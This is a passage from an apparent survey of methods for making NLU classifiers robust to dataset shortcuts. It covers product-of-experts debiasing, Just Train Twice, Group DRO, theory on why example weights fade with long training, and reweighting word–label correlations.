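| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 67.1 |

The shallow model did about as well on HANS as the model designed for it. The main drawback was that reweighting and the product lost about one more point on MNLI. Annealing involves a trade-off. Without it, the product scored 68.5% on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI. In a separate test, Utama and colleagues set $a$ to 0, so that all examples counted almost equally by the end of training. Performance on the challenge set then fell back to the plain model's level, so a model can still learn a shortcut late in training.

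The loss on ordinary data was much larger for paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Without annealing, the product raised F1 on the non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 for a bias-only model designed around word overlap. But F1 on duplicates in the ordinary data dropped from 87.9 to 77.4.

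Utama and colleagues also checked what the shallow model had learned. They trained ten shallow models on different random samples and split the MNLI development set by whether a simple word-overlap classifier got each pair right. The shallow models scored 79–85% on the pairs that classifier got right and 56–59% on the others. They found a similar gap with a hypothesis-only classifier, so the shallow models consistently captured both shortcuts. However, 56–59% is far above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of those correct answers may come from other shortcuts, but some probably come from real inference, which the weights then discourage the main model from learning.

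### A model with few parameters

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the weak model instead of its data. They trained TinyBERT (4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million) on all of MNLI, then trained BERT in a product of experts with it. TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it was right on 99.8% of the entailment pairs and 0.4% of the non-entailment pairs, so it relied almost completely on word overlap.

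To find out what else TinyBERT relied on, Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. They also noticed that it often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a word with negative sentiment, such as "dull" or "boring", a cue they had not set out to find.

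Training against TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3% but lowered non-entailment accuracy to 41.4%. On MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, this combined version scored 77.6% and plain BERT 77.0%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. In question answering, the combined version raised F1 on Adversarial SQuAD from 54.0 to 56.8 and lowered it on ordinary SQuAD from 88.7 to 86.5.

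Using a larger weak model can make the main model much worse. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, BERT scored 97% on the non-entailment pairs in HANS but 3% on the entailment pairs and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The weak model solved most of the training data, including examples that require real inference, so the main model learned mostly from the examples the weak model got wrong. Anyone who checked only the non-entailment score would have thought the method worked very well.

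Later methods changed how the weak model learns. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, attached it to the main model's lower layers and trained the two together. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argued that a three-way classifier is a poor shortcut detector because its probabilities must add up to one. If a pair has neither word overlap nor a negation word, the classifier may be confident in "neutral" only because nothing points to the other labels. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, called a bias expert, and combined all three with the main model in a product. This gave 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, compared with 71.2% and 83.2% for Ghaddar and colleagues' method. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1% on PAWS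 but fell from 91.0% to 86.8% on the ordinary paraphrase data.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure that doesn't use the first model's probabilities at all. They train a model normally but stop early, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a new model on all the data, with each example in $E$ counting $\lambda$ times:

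$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

In practice, they put $\lambda$ copies of each error into the training data. Training has to stop early because a model that trains long enough can memorize the exceptions and leave the error set empty.

They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. For MNLI, the groups combine the label with whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, and plain training did worst on neutral pairs with negation. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its groups depend on which demographic identities the comment mentions. Liu and colleagues also used two image datasets, Waterbirds, which shows birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, and CelebA, which shows celebrities whose hair color correlates with gender. The last column of the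 table gives the result of a method that uses the group of every training example. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Plain, average | Plain, worst group | Train twice, average | Train twice, worst group | Known groups, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 | 57.4 | 91.1 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
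| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 88.9 |

On average, training twice closed 75% of the gap between plain training and training with known groups. On MNLI, it closed only about half, and average accuracy fell by almost four points. The gain on CivilComments was large, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well there as training with known groups.

The error set also works better if it stays fixed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the final model's errors during training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes through the data, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50. They couldn't fully explain this, but a related method that keeps upweighting whichever examples currently have the highest loss also switched between groups during training.

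### Minority, hard and mislabeled examples

A weak model can get an example wrong because a shortcut misleads it, because the example is hard, or because the label is wrong. All three cases produce a high loss, so all three get more weight.

The MNLI results show how imprecise the error set can be. It contained 67.1% of the neutral pairs with negation, the group on which plain training did worst. But these pairs made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data, so the error set must have included about 30% of all training pairs. Some of the other pairs in it were probably minority examples for another shortcut, such as word overlap, but many must have been ordinary difficult pairs.

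Training twice can still help if the error set has the right mix of groups. Liu and colleagues replaced each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The gain on Waterbirds therefore came almost entirely from changing how much weight each group had.

Wrong labels are more harmful because extra weight teaches the model the wrong answer. Suppose that 2% of the MNLI labels were wrong and the first model disagreed with all of them. The error set would then contain about three times as many mislabeled pairs as neutral pairs with negation. The product of experts has the same problem. As Sanh and colleagues point out, when the weak model is confidently wrong about an example, the main model keeps getting a strong push towards the given label even after it has learned to predict that label. This is useful for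 a true exception and harmful for a labeling error. (Noise becomes a larger problem still in next-token prediction.)

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate hard examples from minority ones by giving each example two scores. They first train a model that concentrates on the examples with the lowest loss, so that it learns the shortcut. They then train a second model, multiplying its predictions by the first model's. The first model's accumulated loss on an example is the score for how hard the shortcut feature is, and the second model's is the score for how hard the task features are. On Waterbirds, a model trained normally on 10% of the training data, chosen using both scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than standard training achieved. However, the evidence comes mainly from images, and a mislabeled example would probably still look like a hard one.

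The other weakness of training twice is that someone has to tune when to stop the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues tuned both for worst-group accuracy on a validation set labeled by group. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are worse than plain training's in the table, although that baseline was also tuned on worst-group accuracy. The validation set can be small (119 examples were enough on Waterbirds), but somebody has to know the shortcut to label the groups. The method therefore avoids labeling the training data by group but doesn't really deal with an unknown shortcut. Utama and colleagues' tuning rules come closer, because they don't use the challenge set.

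### What a debiased model still encodes

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* found that debiasing can make a shortcut easier to extract from a model. Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT with and without debiasing, froze it and took the vector it computes for each sentence pair. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this vector whether, for example, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They balanced the probe's data so that guessing would be right half the time.

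The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how easy the information is to find, so they also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the answers to someone who already has the vectors. The probe learns from a first batch of answers and predicts the next, and only its errors and uncertainty cost bits. It then learns from the larger batch and continues. If the property is easy to read from the vectors, the probe needs few examples and the total is small. The result is a compression ratio:

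$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{probe}}}$$

$L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the number of bits needed to send the answers without a probe, which is one bit per example for a yes-or-no property. A ratio of 4 therefore means that sending the answers with the probe takes an average of a quarter of a bit per example.

For word overlap in MNLI, the ratio was 1.9 for BERT before it had learned the task and 3.2 after plain training. With debiasing, it rose to between 3.6 and 4.9. The model with the highest ratio was trained with the debiased focal loss against TinyBERT. That model also scored 74.0% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, compared with 38.9% for plain training. Raising the strength of the focal loss, $\gamma$, from 1 to 4 made word overlap steadily easier to extract.

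In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that improved more on the challenge set also tended to encode the shortcut more clearly. The correlations in those six ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, while the correlation for negation words in MNLI was −0.26. Each is based on only six to eight models, so the exact values mean little. Two debiased models on SNLI were exceptions to the pattern, as they encoded word overlap less clearly than plain BERT but still did better on HANS.

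These results don't mean that debiased models rely more on the shortcut, because the probe shows what can be read from the vector, not what BERT's output layer uses. A model may need to represent word overlap to avoid being misled by it, and in a product of experts, it has to counteract a weak model that predicts from overlap. But the results do show that a better challenge-set score doesn't prove the information is gone. A new classifier trained on the same vectors could probably pick up the shortcut again.

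In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets with two planted shortcuts each and debiased BERT against only one. In one dataset, the task was to tell synonyms from antonyms. The targeted shortcut was a particular word, and the hidden one was matching phrases in the two sentences. They scored how often the model's predictions followed each shortcut, with 0.5 meaning no influence. Reweighting lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.49 for the targeted shortcut but raised it from 0.75 to almost 1.00 for the hidden one. Accuracy on examples without either shortcut stayed at about 67%, so the model had switched shortcuts without getting better at the task. A weak model offers some protection because it can capture several shortcuts, but the main model could still switch to one that the weak model misses.

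### Having a language model propose the shortcuts

A weak model produces weights without naming the shortcut behind them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, instead have a language model suggest possible shortcuts and then test whether a classifier uses them. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples, in batches and without labels, and asked for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for a negation word in the hypothesis. They ran this code on the training data and kept the patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.

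The classifier may not use every pattern in the data, so the next step tests whether it uses each remaining one. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the linked label then falls reliably, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

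On MNLI, this left ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly linked to its label but had no confirmed effect on either model. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of the known shortcuts, which makes their rediscovery less impressive.

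Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the test to film reviews, where it confirmed no sentiment word that correlates with the label as a shortcut. They take this as evidence that the test can tell shortcuts from legitimate cues. But an edit that preserves a review's sentiment will usually replace one sentiment word with another, so the prediction should stay the same even if the model depends on such words.

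The confirmed patterns can define the groups for debiasing. Training BERT with a product of experts, plus weights that balance these groups, raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0% and kept its MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of plain training. However, the baseline was unusually low, and the final score is below the 67–70% that Utama and colleagues reached with a shallow model.

The results on CivilComments were stronger. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% reported earlier for hand-labeled groups. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities and missed "male" and "female". When a product of experts replaced this retraining, patterns from simple word statistics reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for these patterns.

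Ravuru and Srivastava could not use Just Train Twice on CivilComments because their BERT model got only about 3% of the examples wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the first model got roughly 11% of the training data wrong, so the method depends heavily on how early that model stops training. Code-based patterns avoid this problem, but they can only capture shortcuts that a simple check can detect, which excludes most differences in topic or style. When several patterns occur in the same example, the edits also remove them together, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one pattern.

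## Protecting the worst-served group, and why example weights can stop mattering

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between plain training and group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed Group DRO for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It uses groups that a person has defined, rather than inferring minority examples from a model's errors, and gives the most weight to the groups on which the model does badly. Sagawa and colleagues found that it achieves little if training continues until the network fits all its training data. Other researchers found the same for example weights in general, which raises the question of why reweighting ever works.

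### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the training examples in group $g$. Group DRO minimizes the largest of these losses instead of the average over all examples:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The six MultiNLI groups are again the combinations of label and negation. About 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, so a model that relies on negation will do badly on entailed and neutral pairs that contain it. These pairs make up only 1.7% of the training data.

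The worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimize directly. Group DRO therefore gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to one, and solves an equivalent problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two problems are equivalent because the largest possible weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group. Training alternates between the two sides. It first raises each group's weight exponentially with its loss and rescales the weights:

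$$q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\, e^{\nu L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}^{(t-1)}\, e^{\nu L_{h}}}$$

It then changes the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The step size $\nu$ controls how fast the weights move.

The table shows two such steps for MultiNLI. The group sizes are real, but the losses are invented for illustration. All groups start with a weight of 1/6, or 0.167, and $\nu$ is 1, which is larger than the values used in practice.

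| Group | Training pairs | Loss, step 1 | New weight | Loss, step 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.5 | 0.093 |
| Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.3 | 0.051 |
| Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 0.4 | 0.109 | 0.4 | 0.076 |
| Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 1.2 | 0.242 | 1.0 | 0.309 |
| Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.5 | 0.093 |
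| Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.5 | 0.327 | 0.9 | 0.377 |

In the second step, entailed pairs with negation have the highest loss, so their weight grows the fastest. Neutral pairs with negation still have the highest weight, because each weight depends on the sum of the group's losses so far. Using this sum makes training steadier. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings.

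A group's weight is divided among its examples, so each example in a small group can get a very large weight. After the second step, each neutral pair with negation counts about 136 times as much as a neutral pair without it.

A simpler alternative is to fix the weights so that every group has the same total weight. On MultiNLI, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from plain training and well below the 77.7% from Group DRO. Fixed weights depend only on a group's size. For example, they triple the influence of contradictions with negation, even though the shortcut already classifies these correctly. Group DRO lowers a group's weight once the model does well on it.

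Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights can do as well as Group DRO if the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks don't have convex losses. For the non-convex case, they construct an example with two data points where the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

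### Training for too long

Sagawa and colleagues compared plain training with Group DRO under different amounts of regularization, which here means anything that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly. Examples are early stopping and a strong L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss to keep them small. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | Plain, average | Plain, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
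|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, 20 passes | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, 3 passes | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| CelebA, 50 passes | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, 1 pass | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds, 300 passes | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, 1 pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

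With long training, Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. After 20 passes through MultiNLI, BERT was right on at least 99% of the training pairs in every group, with or without Group DRO. When the loss is close to zero in every group, reweighting the groups can barely reduce the largest group loss. The groups differ only on new data, probably because the model has memorized the minority examples without learning a rule that covers them. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since Group DRO did 17 points better there even though both models fit the training data perfectly.

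With early stopping, the model can't fit every group perfectly, so the weights help determine which errors remain. After three passes through the training data, BERT correctly classified 78.6% of the training pairs in its worst group with plain training and 83.3% with Group DRO. Regularization alone doesn't help the worst group. On the two image datasets, it made plain training much worse for that group, because the rare examples were the first ones the model failed to fit.

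A strong L2 penalty worked only for the image models. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar or worse with all of them. So on the language task, the whole gain depended on stopping early.

The groups don't have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for plain training. (Later work applied similar group weights to preference training.)

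### The maximum-margin argument

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether example weights matter at all once a network can fit its training data. They started from a theorem about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. That boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

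A case with two training examples shows why. Put a positive example at $x = 1$ and a negative one at $x = -1$. The classifier computes a score $ax + b$ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero, so its boundary is at $x = -b/a$. Give the positive example a weight of $w$, and use the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy for examples the model classifies confidently and correctly:

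$$L = w\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

For any given $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log w$, which gives

$$\text{boundary} = -\frac{\log w}{2a}, \qquad L = 2\sqrt{w}\,e^{-a}$$

Suppose the positive example counts 256 times as much as the negative one. At $a = 5$, this weight clearly shifts the boundary towards the negative example, to −0.55. But a larger $a$ always allows a lower loss, so training keeps increasing $a$. The boundary is at −0.28 when $a = 10$ and approaches 0, halfway between the two examples, as $a$ grows. This limit is the maximum-margin boundary, and it would be the same for any other positive weight.

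With more examples, the ones closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss as the parameters grow, because the loss on the others shrinks exponentially faster. A constant factor such as $w$ can't offset that difference forever.

However, the effect can take a very long time to disappear. In this example, $a$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so reaching $a = 10$ takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching $a = 5$. The limit may therefore be a poor description of a model trained for a few passes over the data.

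### Tests on images and paraphrases

The theorem covers linear models, so Byrd and Lipton ran experiments to see whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos, using 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the training data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

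The networks also tended to give individual images the same label. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated by comparison, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands seems to have affected these labels no more than changing the random starting point.

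Cats and dogs are distinct, so a perfect classifier would label every image correctly whatever the weights. To test whether this explained the weights' small effect, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too.

For text, they fine-tuned BERT to identify paraphrases in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. The effect of the class weights again faded, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labeled as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

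This difference probably explains why reweighting helped on HANS. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, plain BERT still misclassified 8.5% of its MultiNLI training pairs after three passes, so the weights could still influence what it learned. For the same reason, the argument may not apply to next-token prediction, where a model can rarely predict every token in its training text.

Byrd and Lipton also tested ways to restore the effect of the weights. On CIFAR-10, an L2 penalty preserved part of it, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the explanation, because an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. The practical problem is that the effect of a weight of 10 then depends on the strength of a penalty that seems unrelated to it. Byrd and Lipton didn't test either method on BERT.

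They found one case that the explanation doesn't cover. The weights still affected a residual network, a deeper type of image model, after 1,000 passes. The effect disappeared when they removed batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, but they couldn't say why.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, even after long training. Weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Deletion changes which points the boundary has to separate, whereas a weight only changes how much each point contributes to the loss.

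These experiments all weighted whole classes, not groups defined by a shortcut. The closest evidence on shortcuts comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who found that Group DRO lost nearly all its benefit on MultiNLI after 20 passes over the training data.

### What the theory covers

Later papers proved versions of Byrd and Lipton's claim under different conditions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) showed that when a linear model can separate the data, bounded weights change how quickly training converges to the maximum-margin boundary, but not the boundary it converges to. The remaining distance to that boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Weights that favor examples near the boundary speed up convergence.

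If the data are not linearly separable, the weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues split such data into a linearly separable part and a remainder. On the remainder, no parameters classify every example correctly, so the weights determine which compromise is best.

Their result for neural networks is weaker. It requires that the network separates the training data at some point, that the regularization is vanishingly small, and that multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The last condition rules out the bias terms that networks such as BERT contain. Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the size of the margin doesn't depend on the example weights. Two networks with the same margin could still classify new examples differently.

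In all these results the weights are fixed or settle down, whereas Group DRO keeps changing them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, covered changing weights as well. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is plain training on the average loss.) Their simplest case is a linear model that predicts a number, with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each update is

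$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ the current weight of example $i$. Whatever the weights, the update only adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The total change since the start is therefore always a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end there, and so must plain training.

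Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They extended the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The extension requires a small learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values. For classification, they proved that linear models converge to the maximum-margin boundary. Extending this to wide networks requires some L2 regularization, because otherwise the parameters grow forever and the linear approximation breaks down.

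A weak penalty doesn't restore the effect of the weights. For the squared loss, if a regularized wide network still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of plain training by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, Group DRO likewise worked well only once the penalty kept the network from fitting all the training data.

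The argument probably also applies to the product of experts, which adds $\log b$ from the bias-only model to the main model's scores. Zhai and colleagues note that adding a constant to the scores changes the course of training but not its limit, whereas multiplying them does change the limit. In a linear model with separable data, the main model's scores would eventually grow so large that the added term no longer mattered, as long as the bias-only model never gives a label zero probability.

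Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two strong assumptions, that the network is linear or extremely wide and that training isn't stopped early. Neither holds for BERT fine-tuned for three passes over the data. They argue that early stopping often fails to help in real applications, citing two large comparisons in which methods of this kind rarely beat plain training.

### Keeping the benefit

Early stopping has the most direct evidence on language data. On MultiNLI, Group DRO scored 11 points higher with early stopping than with long training. As with Just Train Twice, the difficulty is knowing when to stop. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) chose the stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four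 datasets fell by an average of 14.9 points for Group DRO and 15.6 for plain training.

The same study compared Group DRO with two simpler ways of balancing the groups. One draws examples from each group equally often, which on average has the same effect as weighting them. The other, subsampling, randomly deletes examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

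| Training | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.6 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Groups drawn equally often | 69.6 | 72.0 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Groups subsampled | 68.9 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 | 86.9 | 87.1 |

Subsampling did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets and took about an eighth as long per pass through the data. Its performance also stayed stable during long training. On MultiNLI, however, it gained only about a point over plain training. Balancing the dataset's six groups at 1,521 pairs each cuts the training set from 206,175 pairs to 9,126. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is unusual because the negation cue helps on only a small share of the examples.

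Plain training also does far better on CelebA here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where it never exceeded 48%. Much of a robust method's apparent benefit can therefore come from tuning on group labels.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that deleting data can reduce a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data contain enough extreme values, even though more data usually makes a model better. A plausible intuition is that a larger group tends to contain more extreme points, which determine the boundary. Deleting examples until the groups are equal in size removes that imbalance, which weights can't do.

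LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested long training on realistic datasets, though they balanced classes, not groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, weighting the smaller class more heavily or sampling it more often raised worst-group accuracy at first, but with further training the model did no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfits the few minority-group examples in the smaller class, which it sees repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent this decline.

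Deleting examples from the larger class avoided this collapse, but on Waterbirds it also shrank an already small group within that class, land birds on water backgrounds. Idrissi and colleagues had found that deleting by class on CivilComments gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, ten points below plain training. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on both datasets by deleting only part of the excess and drawing the remaining examples in balanced proportions.

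The last remedy retrains only the network's output layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, then replaced its output layer with one fitted to a small held-out set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. This assumes that the network has learned the features of the task but gives too much weight to the shortcut.

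They tested the assumption on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the expected background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, so it had learned to recognize the birds without any minority examples. In harder artificial tests, where the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the task, the network did not learn the task features well enough for this to work.

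On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, compared with a published 77.7% for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by less than a point. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as with Group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they retrained the output layer on examples the network had already seen instead of held-out data. We would expect this from the maximum-margin argument, since a network that has memorized its minority examples already separates them, and a new output layer has little to correct.

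Last-layer retraining still needs group labels, though only for the held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later extension that removes this requirement by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. This is adaptive reweighting again, but applied to data the network hasn't memorized. Retraining the last layer also leaves the shortcut in the features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

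## Reweighting thousands of word correlations at once

The methods so far deal with one or a few shortcuts. But in a dataset like SNLI, thousands of words have some link to a label, and most of these links are much weaker than the one for "nobody". In principle, a single set of example weights could remove all these links at once. Serrano and colleagues tried to find such weights for four datasets, but most of the models they trained on the reweighted data were still biased.

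### Words that should not predict the label

The experiment builds on a claim by Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires language understanding. They call a task a competency problem if it meets this condition for every feature $x_i$ and each of its $K$ labels $y$:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

The claim is most surprising for film reviews, because a review with the word "amazing" is usually positive and a program that sorts reviews should use that. Gardner and colleagues attribute the link to how people happen to use the word in reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, and works out the sentiment from how the words combine.

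They describe biased data collection as selective rejection. An annotator draws examples from an unbiased source but rejects a share $r$ of those that pair a certain word with a certain label. If there are two labels, the other label then makes up $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with that word. For instance, if the annotator rejects half of the negative reviews with "amazing", two thirds of the remaining reviews with that word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

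Their test for such words is a z-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples with the word, $\hat p$ is the share of them with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the word and label were unrelated, which is one third in SNLI. For "nobody" and contradiction, $z$ is about 68. Because Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, they used a strict threshold of about 5. A word with 100 occurrences crosses it only if at least 57% of them have the same label, but for a word with 10,000 occurrences, 36% is enough.

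The test therefore picks up common words with a slight imbalance, which a ranking by $\hat p$ alone would miss. The two words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to". These slight imbalances also seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it gave to entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for 50 weakly linked ones. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

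### One set of weights for thousands of words

Serrano and colleagues apply the claim only to NLI and duplicate-question detection, tasks where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. They used QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, for duplicate detection. Their NLI datasets included QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

They looked for a weight $q_i$ for each training example such that, for every word $j$ and every label $y$,

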